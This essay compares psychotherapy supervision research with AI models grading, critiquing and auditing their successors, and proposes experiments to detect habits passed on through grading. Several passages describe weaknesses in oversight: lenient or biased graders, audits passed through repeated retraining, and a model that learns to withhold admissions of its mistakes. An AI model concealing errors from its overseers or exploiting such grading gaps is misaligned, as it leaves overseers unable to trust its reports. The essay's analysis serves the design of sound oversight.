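# What psychotherapy supervision research suggests about AI models overseeing successor models

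## How therapists are supervised and how models oversee their successors

In clinical supervision, a more experienced therapist regularly oversees a therapist's work, teaching and evaluating them. Many countries require it for anyone training as a psychotherapist. The therapist under supervision is the trainee (many papers use "supervisee"), and the person receiving therapy is the client. The supervisor is not in the room for most of the therapy.

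AI companies use a loosely similar arrangement, in which an existing language model (the supervisor model) grades, critiques, coaches and audits the newer model that will replace it (the successor model). Psychotherapy researchers have spent decades studying what can go wrong between supervisors and trainees, such as habits passing from one to the other, trainees withholding information, and supervisors grading too kindly. Some of this research might help people who design oversight for AI, but no known study tests the comparison directly, so any conclusions about models drawn from it are inferences.

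### What happens in clinical supervision

The standard American definition of supervision comes from a textbook by Bernard and Goodyear. It describes an extended relationship, openly hierarchical and evaluative, in which a senior member of a profession works to improve a junior member's work, monitors the service clients receive and acts as gatekeeper to the profession. Wise and Fitzsimmons-Craft, in *Becoming a Competent and Ethical Clinical Supervisor*, point out that the supervisor works indirectly, trying to change the behaviour of someone who is trying to change something for the client. The supervisor can still be legally responsible for the treatment, in which case the trainee has to give the client the supervisor's name.

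A supervision session is mostly talk about cases. The trainee describes what happened with a client and guesses what keeps the client's problem going. The supervisor asks why the trainee chose a particular technique and perhaps demonstrates another, and they plan the next therapy session together. Wise and Fitzsimmons-Craft sort this activity by the supervisor's role. The supervisor acts as a teacher when showing a beginner how to assess suicide risk, and more like a counsellor when talking through why one client makes the trainee more anxious than the others. Later on, the supervisor may act mainly as a consultant, for example by helping the trainee think about how to adapt a standard treatment to a client's cultural background.

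Ordinary clinics leave little time for any of this. *Objective coding of content and techniques in workplace-based supervision of an EBT* (Dorsey, Kerns and colleagues, 2018) analyzed audio recordings of 438 supervision sessions between 28 supervisors and 70 clinicians in Washington State's public mental health system. The average session lasted 26 minutes and covered about two cases, or some 12 minutes each. Supervisors offered supportive listening in 99% of sessions and clinical suggestions in 86%. Clinicians rehearsed a technique in 16%. Supervisors reviewed some of the actual therapy in only 5%, counting both recordings and written work a child had produced in therapy. The study covered only working clinicians' cases in one trauma treatment, so the numbers may not apply to university training clinics, where courses often require observation.

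Trainees report something similar. *Topics and techniques in clinical supervision in psychotherapy training* (Weck, Kaufmann and Witthöft, 2017) describes a survey of 791 trainees in Germany, where a licensed supervisor must oversee at least every fourth therapy session. Case discussion was by far the most common technique. Live observation averaged about 1.1 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 4 ("often"), and 46% of trainees said their supervision never used audio or video recordings. In an older British survey of practising therapists, about 52% said the same.

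Supervisors give a more favorable account. In an Australian survey, 29% of them said they never reviewed recordings, and in a British one, 99% said they did so at least sometimes. Weck and colleagues note that the British sample held leading positions in the field, and that practice may have changed. Only 44% of those invited responded to the British survey, and 18% to the Australian one. It would still be unwise to rely on supervisors' own reports of how much they see.

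Supervisors usually rely on the trainee's own account, sometimes with case notes. In *Supervisor vs Therapist*, an episode of the podcast Psychotherapy and Applied Psychology, the textbook author Goodyear explained the problems with this. No spoken account of an hour's therapy is complete, trainees don't yet know what is worth reporting, and they want to look good, so they remember selectively. He said that trainees in Korea, and apparently in China, bring an annotated transcript of the therapy session, which gives the supervisor a much clearer picture. Similarly, one therapist interviewed for *Effects of adding video feedback to emotionally focused therapy supervision* said that video shifted the discussion from what the therapist had reported doing to what the therapist had done. Self-report is still useful because trainees can describe feelings that may not show on tape, such as dread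 of seeing a particular client.

### Teaching, support and gatekeeping

British writers usually divide the supervisor's work into three jobs, which Milne and Watkins (2014), in *Defining and Understanding Clinical Supervision*, call formative (teaching), restorative (support) and normative (quality control, including gatekeeping). The scheme is older than most of the research. According to *Evaluation of an inter-professional training program for student clinical supervision in Australia*, Kadushin presented it to American social workers in 1976 and Proctor adapted it for British counsellors in 1987.

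Supervisors teach more than skills. *Learning Processes and Acquisition of Knowledge and Skills in Training and Supervision* lists passing on the culture of psychotherapy, including its ethics, among supervision's core functions. Some copying is therefore intended, and a trainee who picks up nothing from the supervisor has had bad supervision. The worry is only about what the trainee picks up beyond what was intended.

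Support means helping the trainee cope with work that is often distressing. It is unethical for the supervisor to become the trainee's therapist, but Goodyear told Psychotherapy and Applied Psychology that a supervisor may explore why a particular client irritates the trainee, as long as the discussion stays focused on that client.

People disagree about the supervisor's role as gatekeeper. *Using clinical supervision to improve the quality and safety of patient care* cites both Milne, who holds that supervision without evaluation is just coaching or mentoring, and England's health care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, which has said that clinical supervision does not include evaluation. Practice also differs by country. American supervisors help decide who may enter the profession, but supervisors in China have no such role because the country does not yet license psychotherapists.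 Goodyear said that some supervisors there soften their criticism to avoid losing a customer when trainees pay them directly.

When supervisors do evaluate trainees, the evaluation can be formative or summative. Formative evaluation is ongoing feedback, usually about one skill, to help the trainee improve. Summative evaluation is formal, covers the whole range of skills, and typically happens at the middle and end of an academic year. It can end a trainee's career. Goodyear thinks supervisors often mix the two and do neither especially well.

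Skill as a therapist does not guarantee skill as a supervisor. The American Psychological Association's revised guidelines, approved in August 2025, treat supervision as a distinct competence that requires dedicated training (APA, 2026, preface). When Weck and colleagues ran their survey, Germany required supervisors to have only five years of practice after accreditation and three years as a lecturer.

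### What a supervisor model does

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A supervisor model can affect a successor's weights, or people's decisions about the successor, in several ways.

The most direct is grading. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Whatever assigns the score is the grader. It can be a simple program that checks whether code passes its tests, or it can be a language model, in which case people also call it a judge. In a simple version, the successor writes several answers to one prompt x, and each answer y contributes a change to the weights of

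Δθ = η · (r − b) · ∇ log p(y | x)

Here r is the answer's score, b is the batch's average score, p(y | x) is the probability that the successor gives that answer, and η is the step size. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient ∇ log p(y | x) makes the answer more likely. The update therefore makes answers that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

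When training compares each answer's score with the group average, a grader's leniency changes the update only if it is uneven. Suppose four answers deserve scores of 9, 5, 5 and 1. The average is 5, so training reinforces the first answer, discourages the last and leaves the middle two unchanged. If the grader scores every answer two points too high, the scores become 11, 7, 7 and 3, but the average also rises by two, so the update is the same. If the grader adds two points only to the second answer, because it sounds confident, the scores are 9, 7, 5 and 1 and the average is 5.5. Training now favours the second answer over the third, although neither is better.

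*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced this form of AI feedback into training. The researchers had a model critique and revise its own answers against a short list of written principles, then used a model's choices between pairs of answers to build the reward for harmlessness.

In critique, or coaching, the supervisor model writes out what is wrong with an answer, and the successor revises it. The critique improves only that answer unless developers then train the successor on the revision. A critique carries more information than a score because it can identify the faulty step in a proof, while a low score shows only that the proof is flawed.

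Auditing comes at or near the end. The supervisor model tests the finished successor in awkward situations, often by playing the user in a long conversation, and scores the transcripts for behavior such as deception or helping with dangerous requests. The result goes to the people who decide whether to release the model. General leniency does matter here, because an audit compares the successor with a fixed standard, and a model that should fail by one point will pass if every score is two points too high. Auditing can also easily become a slow form of grading if developers keep retraining a model until it passes the same audit.

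Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, differs from all of these, though it often happens alongside them. A graded successor writes its own answers and the grader only selects among them, whereas a distilled successor learns to reproduce text the other model wrote. Distillation therefore probably passes on more incidental habits, much as a trainee might pick up more from watching a supervisor work than from getting marks. Experiments would have to measure how much it passes on.

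### How far the two arrangements correspond

The rough correspondences are these:

| Part of the arrangement | In the clinic | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees | Supervisor | Earlier model |
| Who does the work | Trainee | Successor model |
| Who receives it | Client | User |
| Record of the work | Session recording | Transcript |
| Test of success | Client outcome | Checked result, such as code that passes its tests |

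The bottom row is the weakest. Many researchers regard client outcome as the acid test of supervision, but *Beyond the “Acid Test”* finds no consensus that it is, and the evidence that supervision helps clients at all is thin. Checked results are much firmer, but they exist for mathematics and programming and hardly at all for personal conversations, such as one about a divorce.

The biggest difference is how directly an evaluation changes the one being evaluated. A trainee can argue with a criticism, half accept it or forget it by the following week, but reinforcement learning uses a successor model's score directly to update its weights. Grading also merges two kinds of evaluation that clinicians try to keep apart, because each score is feedback on one piece of work and also has permanent consequences. A grader's small, consistent error, repeated over a very large number of answers, could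 therefore have a larger effect than the same error by a supervisor who spends 12 minutes on a case.

A supervisor model may also share more of its origins with its successor than a human supervisor shares with a trainee. The two people may have read the same textbooks or even attended the same programme, but they have lived separate lives. Two models from one company may have learned from largely the same text, and the successor may have started from the earlier model's weights or trained on its outputs. If both models have the same gap, the supervisor model's approval is weaker evidence than it appears, because it adds little independent judgment.

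Wise and Fitzsimmons-Craft call it a good general rule that nobody should supervise a treatment they are not competent to provide themselves. Much AI oversight breaks this rule from the outset, because the successor is often the more capable model. Bai and colleagues recognized this problem in 2022. They thought AI supervision might work for very capable systems if the supervisor's ability could grow in proportion to the supervised model's, and if the supervisor stayed aligned with its developers' goals. Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, which helps, but that depends a great deal on the task.

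Supervisor models have better access to the work they oversee. They can read thousands of transcripts in full, while the German trainees' supervisors relied mostly on what the trainees told them. Much of what clinicians have learned about the weakness of self-report may therefore matter less for AI, at least where developers use the full transcript rather than the successor's summary of it. However, a transcript doesn't show the computation behind what the model wrote.

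The remaining difference is motive, since trainees hold things back for human reasons that a model need not share. *Contributory Factors to Self‐Disclosure in Clinical Supervision* describes a small study in which researchers replayed video of supervision sessions to three trainees and asked what they had been thinking and feeling. The themes included performance anxiety, self-judgement and avoidance. A model could come to withhold things without any of these, because if a grader marks down answers that admit a mistake, training will make such admissions rarer. The remedies would then differ. Clinicians generally agree that trainees disclose more when they have a strong alliance with the supervisor, meaning a personal bond and agreement on goals and tasks, but for a model the obvious remedy is to change the scoring. The supportive part of a supervisor's job also has no clear counterpart in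 overseeing a model.

Research on psychotherapy supervision and research on models overseeing their successors have developed separately. When psychotherapists write about AI in supervision, they usually mean software that helps people. Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy*, discuss five uses of AI, from simulated patients to tools that draft clinical notes, and the trainee is human in all five. One report can't show that nobody has connected the two subjects, but it gives a fair idea of what clinicians are focusing on.

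The comparison can therefore provide hypotheses to test in models. For example, if trainee therapists inherit their supervisors' blind spots, the kinds of case on which a supervisor systematically errs, a developer has a reason to check whether successor models do the same. The developer could plant known errors of many kinds in a set of answers and record which kinds the supervisor model misses. The next step would be to test whether a successor trained on that model's grades makes those errors more often than a successor trained with a different grader. If it doesn't, the clinical finding does not transfer to models, even if it holds for therapists.

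## Close studies of supervision sessions: is parallel process real?

Psychotherapists have long suspected that patterns of behaviour from therapy reappear in supervision, and that patterns from supervision reappear in therapy. They call this parallel process. When Aldrich and Hess surveyed American psychologists in 1986, about half of those who replied said they had experienced something like it in their own supervision. The evidence for parallel process is thin despite its popularity, and most of it cannot show whether a pattern moved from one relationship to the other or the two relationships were alike anyway.

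### The theory and its two directions

The psychoanalyst Harold Searles described a "reflection process" in 1955. He thought a supervisor's emotions during supervision could reflect what was going on in the therapy, and so help the supervisor understand it. For example, a supervisor who suddenly feels useless might take this as a clue that the trainee feels useless with the client.

*Parallel Process* (Pollack, 1990) details Searles's explanation, in which a very anxious client stirs up a similar anxiety in the therapist, who copes by unconsciously identifying with the client. The therapist then acts this out in supervision, either by behaving as the client did or by taking the complementary role. For example, a therapist with a confused client may seem confused, while one with an accusing client may arrive feeling accused. Searles thought that the most anxious of the three people sets off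 the process. This is usually the client, so the pattern usually passes from client to therapist to supervisor, but he allowed that a very anxious supervisor could reverse it.

Ekstein and Wallerstein (1958) relied less on the language of illness. They pointed out that clients and trainees are both there to learn, and that both want to change but also resist it. In their account, each trainee has habitual ways of avoiding learning, which show up with both the client and the supervisor. The trainee also responds most to whatever in the client's problems resembles their own. This explanation depends largely on the trainee's character, which complicates the search for evidence, because a stable character could make the two relationships look similar without anything passing between them.

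Doehrman, whose 1971 dissertation was published in 1976, objected that Searles had described influence as moving only from client to supervisor. She argued that it also moves from supervisor to client. In her account, being junior to the supervisor makes the trainee anxious, and the anxiety revives ways of relating learned early in life. The trainee acts these out with the supervisor and then carries the resulting problems into the therapy.

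Two invented examples show the difference between upward and downward parallel process. In the upward case, a client finds a reason why every suggestion will fail, and at the next supervision session a normally receptive trainee does the same with the supervisor's suggestions. In the downward case, a supervisor who is short of time keeps interrupting and giving instructions, and the next day the trainee, normally a patient listener, does the same to the client.

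### Interviews and single cases

Doehrman followed eight triads, each made up of a client, a trainee and a supervisor. The triads overlapped heavily because the eight clients shared four trainees and two supervisors. The researchers interviewed each trainee and supervisor together every week for 20 weeks, and interviewed the clients after most of their therapy sessions.

Doehrman reported parallels in every case. The trainees treated their clients the way they felt their supervisors treated them, or the opposite way. All four trainees also identified for a while with one of their clients and acted out that client's behaviour in supervision. *Exploring Parallel Process in Supervisory and Therapeutic Processes* (Fallis, 2025) describes her account of a deadlock between trainee and supervisor that reappeared in the therapy and ended there once the trainee and supervisor had resolved their own.

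The interviewers knew what the researchers hoped to find, and counting "the same or the opposite" as a parallel is a very generous rule. If a supervisor is bossy, both a bossy trainee and a meek one count. The deadlocks are more interesting, because a trainee's fixed personality would not explain why both relationships improved together. But a simpler explanation than unconscious re-enactment is that a trainee who is getting on with the supervisor again gets better advice about the client.

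The same generous rule is a problem in a study by Clavere (1982), who measured how attractive the members of ten triads found each other as people to deal with. As attraction rose in therapy, attraction in supervision rose in some triads and fell in others, about equally often. Clavere concluded that each relationship explained 25% of the variance in the other. But squaring a correlation removes its sign, so positive and negative correlations both raise this figure. Two unrelated sets of n normally distributed measurements have an expected squared correlation of 1/(n − 1), which is 25% for five measurements. An even mix of rises and falls is also roughly what chance would produce.

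Other researchers looked closely at one triad of client, trainee and supervisor at a time. Friedlander, Siegel and Brenock (1989) studied eight sessions of counselling and found that the trainee led the counselling warmly and the client cooperated, while in supervision the supervisor led warmly and the trainee cooperated. This looks like a parallel, but it also looks like what happens when a polite person receives help from a kind one. Jacobsen (2007) examined recordings of two therapy sessions and the supervision session between them, and saw anxiety move from the client to the trainee and then into supervision, where the supervisor contained it. A second examiner checked the recordings independently but was also looking for parallel process.

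Few other studies of parallel process existed before 2012. *Psychoanalytic Constructs in Psychotherapy Supervision*, a review of the data behind three popular ideas about supervision, found 17 studies of the alliance between supervisor and trainee and one of parallel process. Pollack had counted three on parallel process by 1990, so the review presumably had stricter criteria for including studies.

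### Seventeen triads, coded turn by turn

Tracey, Bludworth and Glidden-Tracey improved on this considerably in *Are There Parallel Processes in Psychotherapy Supervision?* (*Psychotherapy*, 2012). They recorded 17 triads over one semester at a university training clinic where the trainees were master's students.

The researchers had raters code each speaking turn instead of asking people what had happened. The rating scale has eight types of turn, arranged around a circle whose two axes are dominance, from leading to following, and affiliation, from friendly to hostile. "Let's begin with how your week went" would be friendly and fairly dominant, and a sullen "if you say so" would be unfriendly and submissive. The raters coded whole supervision sessions, but only the middle 20 minutes of each therapy session.

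The researchers compared people with their own usual behaviour. It would prove little if a quiet trainee with a quiet client was quiet in supervision. They wanted to know whether the trainee departed from their normal way of behaving with the supervisor, and did so in the direction of how the client had just behaved. In simplified form, the upward test fits

T = T̄ + β(C − C̄) + e

T is the trainee's dominance in this supervision session, and T̄ is the trainee's usual dominance with the supervisor. C is the client's dominance in the preceding therapy session, C̄ is the client's usual dominance, and e is the unexplained remainder. Suppose a client who usually scores 2 scores 4 this week, and the trainee, who usually scores 1 in supervision, scores 1.5. That fits a β of 0.25, meaning a quarter of the client's departure from their usual score reappeared in the trainee. If nothing carries over,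 β should be about zero. The downward test works the same way, using the supervisor's behaviour to predict the trainee's in the next therapy session.

Tracey and colleagues found matching in both directions. In supervision, trainees moved away from their usual behaviour and acted somewhat more like the client they were discussing. Back in therapy, they acted somewhat more the way the supervisor had acted with them.

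They also measured clients' distress with a 45-item self-report questionnaire. Clients tended to do better when their therapist's behaviour grew more like the supervisor's over time, in both dominance and friendliness. Copying a good supervisor may help clients. But a client who is improving is also easier to treat calmly and confidently, which is presumably how the supervisor behaves, so improvement could have caused some of the similarity. Seventeen triads are too few to separate these explanations. Fallis also notes gaps in the data, caused by inaudible tapes, missed recordings and clients who started late or left early.

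### Could a parallel be only a parallel?

The journal printed a reply by Watkins in the same issue. *Parallel Process in Multicultural Supervision* (Zetzer, 2015) introduces the two articles as a pair, one providing evidence for parallel process and the other questioning it. Watkins objected that two relationships can resemble each other, for several possible reasons, without either having influenced the other.

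One possible explanation is the trainee's stable style. Somebody who defers to everyone will defer to both supervisors and clients, and an observer who sees both relationships will notice the likeness. This is a serious problem for Doehrman's interviews but much less of one for Tracey and colleagues, who compared people with their own usual behaviour, which already includes any trait that stays the same from week to week.

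The ordinary influence of one person's behaviour on another's is harder to rule out. Psychologists who study conversation have found that friendliness tends to invite friendliness, and dominance to invite submission. If a client is unusually warm on Monday, the trainee will probably warm up too, and may still be in a good mood at supervision on Tuesday. The trainee then matches the client without having unconsciously identified with them.

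Dominance is a better test because a mood carried over in this way should make the trainee less like the client. A domineering client pushes the trainee into following, and the trainee would still be subdued in supervision. A match on dominance therefore needs another explanation. The trainee may be identifying with the client, or the supervisor may hear about the difficult session and decide to hold back and listen, which leaves the trainee to lead the conversation. Retelling the session might also be enough to produce a resemblance. Arlow, a psychoanalyst writing in 1963, observed that therapists describing a case sometimes slip from reporting the client's experience into reliving it. A trainee who acts out the client's angry remarks for the supervisor could easily sound angry to a rater.

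These cases count against Searles's theory of why something from therapy carries over into supervision, but not against the claim that it does, because the therapy still affected the supervision in all of them.

Therapy and supervision sessions could match even if neither influenced the other, because both relationships develop over the same semester. Clients usually relax as they get to know a therapist, and trainees relax as they get to know a supervisor, so both kinds of session could become friendlier over time. Comparing people with their own average doesn't fully remove this effect, because everyone would be less friendly than their average early on and friendlier later. A good check would be to try to predict a trainee's behaviour from another trainee's client, seen in the same week. If that client predicts it as well as the trainee's own client does, the match came from the shared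 timing.

### The roles and the rater

Pollack's data bear on another possibility, that people receiving help simply behave alike. The study covered 30 triads in Virginia, Maryland and Washington, D.C. After a therapy session, the therapist filled in a 96-item checklist of the client's behaviour. The therapist discussed that client at the next supervision session, and the supervisor then filled in the same checklist about the therapist. Pollack then correlated the two profiles across the checklist's 16 categories.

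The profiles correlated significantly in 20 of the 30 triads, and on average one profile explained about 20% of the variation in the other. Pollack took this to confirm parallel process. There was no sign that people paralleled each other by doing the opposite, which weakens the case for Doehrman's generous rule.

The other results fit the theory poorly. Searles thought anxiety triggered parallel process, but participants' anxiety did not significantly predict how closely a triad matched. Triads with more anxious clients tended to match less closely, although that trend could easily be chance. Searles also expected the therapist's experience and how early in the therapy the session fell to matter, but neither predicted the match. These results don't decisively refute the theory, because the therapists and supervisors reported little anxiety.

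As groups, clients and therapists under supervision had almost the same profile. Both were mostly friendly and seldom hostile, though the clients scored higher throughout. Pollack therefore preferred the explanation that both are receiving help and that this role shapes how they act.

This affects how to read the 67%. Suppose a client scores 6 for friendly dominance, 8 for friendly submission, 2 for hostile dominance and 3 for hostile submission. A therapist who has never heard of this client scores 5, 7, 1 and 2 in supervision. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 1.0 because each of the therapist's scores is exactly one point lower. Scores for any two pleasant people would correlate strongly on this checklist. Pollack acknowledged that the likeness might come from the checklist itself and that the study lacked a control group. Pairing each client with therapists from the other 29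 triads, to see whether the true pairs matched any better, would have partly addressed this using the existing data. Without that comparison, the study shows that matching is common but gives no reason to think that anything was passed on.

Another weakness, which Fallis illustrates, is that the same person often reports on both halves of a parallel. This thesis from Saint Paul University in Ottawa surveyed 21 client-trainee pairs, involving 18 trainees, three times in one semester. Clients rated their alliance with the trainee, and trainees separately rated their alliances with the client and the supervisor.

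| Ratings compared | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee on therapy, trainee on supervision | 0.43 | 0.61* | 0.41 |
| Client on therapy, trainee on supervision | −0.31 | −0.49* | −0.28 |
| Client on therapy, trainee on therapy | 0.11 | −0.34 | 0.33 |

The numbers are correlations, and an asterisk marks those that are statistically significant. When trainees rated both relationships, the ratings were positively correlated, but only the second survey's result was significant, and it came from 13 pairs. When clients rated the therapy relationship instead, the correlation was negative, and their ratings did not agree with the trainees' ratings of the same relationship.

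Questions about warmth gave a similar result. Trainees rated how warm their relationships with the client and the supervisor were at their best, and the two ratings correlated at 0.62. Clients' ratings of warmth at its best correlated with trainees' ratings of supervision at only 0.10. If a good relationship in supervision carried over into therapy, clients should notice at least some of it. More likely, some trainees give high ratings to everything. Fallis counted the correlation between trainees' own ratings as partial support for parallel process, which seems too generous.

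Another recent study, by Zetzer and colleagues (2020), could not have found evidence against parallel process because it included only cases that fitted the researchers' definition of it. They interviewed nine experienced psychodynamic supervisors, who each described a case from the previous two years in which a pattern had carried over from therapy into supervision. In all nine cases, the supervisor's response to it had gone well. Studies like this can show how supervisors use the concept, but not how often it applies. Watkins (2017) warned that a supervisor who wrongly sees parallel process may strain the relationship with the trainee and leave the real problem unsolved. Sometimes that problem is a gap in the trainee's skill.

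Tracey and colleagues therefore provide the only good evidence that behaviour carries over from one relationship to the other. Their study makes a modest, short-lived carry-over plausible, but 17 triads from one clinic is a small sample for a claim about supervision in general, and neither of the newer studies repeats the turn-by-turn comparison.

### What a matching test on models would need

A supervisor model and its successor will often behave alike before either has influenced the other, because they share origins. Finding a shared habit would therefore show about as much as Pollack's 67%, so the test has to show that the habit came from the supervision.

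Developers can do something that no clinic can, which is to make identical copies of the trainee. They could start with several copies of one successor model and assign each at random to a different grader. Each grader would have a different harmless habit that the developers had planted, such as favouring answers that put the main objection first. The habit should be arbitrary, so that the successor would be unlikely to pick it up just by learning to do the task well. After training, the developers would calculate

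D = average of m(i, i) − average of m(i, j), for j ≠ i

Here m(i, j) is the share of test answers in which successor i shows the habit of grader j. The first average covers each successor paired with its own grader, and the second covers the mismatched pairs. If successors show their own grader's habit in 30% of answers and the other graders' habits in 28%, the shared origin and the task account for nearly all the resemblance, and grading accounts for at most two points. Several training runs per grader would show whether a difference that small is noise.

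A separate program or an independent judge should count the habits, since a grader that favors a habit might also overcount it, much as Fallis's trainees may have rated both relationships generously. The successor's prompt should also contain none of the grader's comments during the test. If the model is only copying a critique it has just read, the habit may disappear when the critique is removed.

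Developers would need to test upward influence separately. Reading a successor's answers doesn't change a supervisor model's weights, so one session can affect the next only if some text carries over. A later section describes such a case, an experiment on agents whose notes from earlier sessions alter their grading. Developers could have the supervisor score the same answer three times: after reading that successor's earlier transcripts, after reading an unrelated model's transcripts of similar length and quality, and after reading nothing. If the first two scores agree but differ from the third, reading transcripts in general shifts the grading. Only a consistent gap between the first two would suggest that the particular successor influences it.

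## Surveys and rating studies: what trainees copy, what they hide and how supervisors grade

The carry-over that Tracey and colleagues measured lasted only from one session to the next. To look for longer-lasting influence, researchers have mostly used questionnaires, sometimes repeating them years later. They have also used questionnaires to study what trainees withhold from their supervisors, and have compared the scores supervisors give with those from outside observers. Most of these samples are much larger than 17 triads, but many of the answers depend on what people remember and are willing to report.

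### Do trainees take on their supervisors' views?

Therapists differ in theoretical orientation, the school of therapy they favour. A psychoanalytic therapist looks for unconscious conflicts, a cognitive-behavioural therapist tries to change present thoughts and habits, and an experiential therapist works with the feelings that come up in the session. Orientation is an obvious thing for a trainee to pick up from a supervisor.

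Guest (1986) looked for this in a University of Arizona dissertation, which led to the article usually cited as Guest and Beutler (1988). The sample was 16 trainees, from three successive intakes of a one-year programme, and 11 supervisors. Guest measured the trainees' orientation and personal values at the start and end of the year, and their orientation again three to five years after they left.

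The trainees arrived favouring psychoanalytic and experiential therapy and disliking cognitive-behavioural therapy. By the follow-up, they were more firmly psychoanalytic, more accepting of cognitive-behavioural therapy and less keen on experiential therapy. Their supervisors' orientations mostly did not predict how they changed during the training year, but the follow-up data suggested that supervisors had influenced the views their former trainees held by then.

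The influence may have been delayed, since a trainee might only appreciate a supervisor's approach after some years of working alone. But other things could also have changed trainees' views over those three to five years. A trainee who already leaned towards a supervisor's school could have taken a job at a clinic that practised it, and moved further that way because of the new colleagues. Cognitive-behavioural therapy was also becoming more popular across the profession, which would have made people more accepting of it regardless of who had supervised them.

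The sample is too small to settle this. With 16 people, a simple correlation must reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so supervisors could have had a moderate influence during the year without Guest detecting it. The positive result at follow-up could also be luck. Someone who runs ten independent tests at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false positive.

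The trainees' values already resembled their supervisors' when they arrived, and changed little during the year. Where they did change, the trainee's personality predicted the change more often than the supervisor's values did. The resemblance probably arose because the programme admitted people who were like its staff, or because such people chose to apply. Researchers who measured values only at the end of the year might well have credited the supervision instead.

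A grader and its successor have shared origins, which could mislead AI developers in the same way. Developers would therefore need to measure a habit in the successor before the grader scores anything, and again afterwards. Guest's follow-up result is a weak reason to measure it a third time, after any later stages of training.

Trainees may also copy the way their supervisors supervise. An article from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes a survey by Crook-Lyon and colleagues (2011), in which trainees named their own experience of supervision as the main influence on how they supervised others. In a related survey, only half of the interns who had supervised a trainee had completed a graduate course in supervision, so the rest may have had little besides their own experience to draw on. The trainees in the first survey were giving their opinions about what influenced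 them, and such opinions are often wrong. Still, a successor model may become the next supervisor model, so it would make sense to test its grading as well as its answers.

### Can a serious fault pass from educator to student?

*Sexual Intimacy in Psychology Training* (Pope, Levenson and Schover, 1979) is the study people most often read as showing that educators pass a fault down to their students. The researchers sent 1,000 questionnaires to members of the American Psychological Association's psychotherapy division and analyzed 481 replies. They asked whether respondents, as graduate students, had had sexual contact with their teachers, administrators or clinical supervisors, and whether they had later had it with their own students or clients. The association had already declared sex with clients unethical, but psychologists had no clear guidelines about sex with students.

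About 16.5% of the women and 3% of the men reported sexual contact with an educator. Of the women who reported such contact, 23% also reported sexual contact as professionals, compared with 6% of the other women. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in a hundred.

The 23% counts sexual contact with students and clients together, so it is not a rate of contact with clients alone. It also isn't specific to supervision. Of the women who had had sexual contact with an educator, 75% had had it with a teacher and 47% with a clinical supervisor, including some with both. Only about 13 of the 220 women in the sample reported any sexual contact as professionals, so the 23% can represent only very few people.

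The men's answers are stronger evidence against the idea that the fault is passed down. About 49 of the 245 men reported sexual contact with students or clients, but only seven reported it with their own educators. Even if those seven were all among the 49, at least 42 men had done this without having had such contact as students themselves. They may, however, have seen others do it and suffer no consequences.

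Seven men were too few to test for a link like the one among the women. Pope and colleagues asked whether the women's result reflected modelling, in which students learn from their educators' example, and left the question open. A department's culture could also produce this result. If teachers had sex with students and nobody objected, women there would have been more likely to have such an experience and to learn that the profession tolerated it, even if their own educator's example made no difference. The link could also arise if educators approached students whose circumstances made them more likely to breach professional boundaries later.

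People also differ in how honest they are about such things, and someone who admits to one embarrassing experience on a questionnaire may be readier to admit to another. People who returned the questionnaire late reported more contact with educators as students and more contact with students or clients as professionals (22% of late responders, compared with 6% of early ones). Whatever made people reply late was therefore associated with both kinds of contact they reported, and something similar could explain part of the link among the women.

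Modelling should also change what students believe, and there is some sign of this. Half of the women who had had sexual contact with educators rejected the idea that such relationships could benefit both people, compared with 85% of the other women. But these women could have held their beliefs before the contact, or adopted them later to make sense of it. Beliefs also didn't reliably predict conduct, since 43% of the respondents who had had sex with students or clients said such relationships were clearly not beneficial to both people.

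A one-time survey of people's memories can show that two experiences tend to occur together, but not that one led to the other. The men's answers are one more reason to compare successor models that had different graders. Developers should also watch what the successor does, because a model might describe a practice as wrong and still follow it.

### What trainees withhold

According to another article from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, over 97% of the trainees whom Ladany and colleagues surveyed in 1996 said they had withheld information from their supervisors. Most were doctoral students in counselling and clinical psychology. They most often withheld negative reactions to the supervisor, personal issues, clinical mistakes and worries about evaluation. They said they had kept quiet because the matter seemed unimportant or too personal, because they had negative feelings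 about it, or because they had a poor alliance with the supervisor.

Mehr, Ladany and Caskie (2010) asked 204 trainees about only their most recent supervision session. In that session, 84.3% had withheld something, most often a negative experience of the supervision itself. Trainees withheld an average of 2.68 items, or about 3.2 among those who withheld anything. The 84.3% fits well with the earlier figure, because if every trainee had an independent 84.3% chance of withholding something in each session, 97.5% would have done so at least once in two sessions.

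Counsellors also withhold information from their supervisors after they graduate. Cook, Welfare and Jones surveyed American counsellors who had finished their degrees but still needed supervision to get a licence, and 95.3% withheld something. In earlier studies of trainees, the figure ranged from 60% to 97.2%.

In these percentages, a trainee who played down a small annoyance counts the same as one who hid a dangerous mistake. Cook, Welfare and Jones also asked whether participants had withheld each kind of information completely. Almost everyone held back a little, but very few had completely withheld any particular kind of information. The client-related matter most often withheld completely was personal issues related to the work, which only five participants (4.7%) had withheld.

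Reported rates of nondisclosure also depend heavily on how the question is worded, so there is probably no single rate. Yourman and Farber (1996) asked trainees how often they told the supervisor what he or she wanted to hear, and 47% admitted doing so at moderate to high frequency. Žvelc and Žvelc, in *Supervisees’ experience of non-disclosure in psychotherapy supervision*, cite the same study as finding that 30% to 40% concealed information at least occasionally. They add that Walsh and colleagues (2002) got different results by asking participants to think of a clinical mistake they had made.

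Trainees' caution is understandable. Cook, Welfare and Romero point out that supervisors want trainees to raise whatever matters most for their development, and then use what they hear to evaluate them. The evaluation affects whether a trainee passes a placement, graduates and finds a job. Mehr and colleagues found that anxious trainees withheld more, and that trainees who rated their alliance with their supervisor highly withheld less.

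A better alliance may make trainees more open, but withholding could also damage the alliance. When Hess and colleagues (2008) interviewed interns, those in problematic supervision said that withholding had harmed their relationship with the supervisor. A difficult case might also make a trainee anxious and give them more to hide. And because the same person usually rates the alliance and reports the withholding, trainees' general unhappiness could affect both answers and produce a correlation, much as Fallis's trainees may have produced one by rating everything highly.

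These surveys also miss whatever the trainee failed to notice. A trainee who did not notice that the client was frightened will not report withholding it, though the supervisor may have needed to know about the fear more than anything the trainee knowingly withheld. Researchers could find such omissions by comparing a recording of the therapy with what the trainee said about it in supervision.

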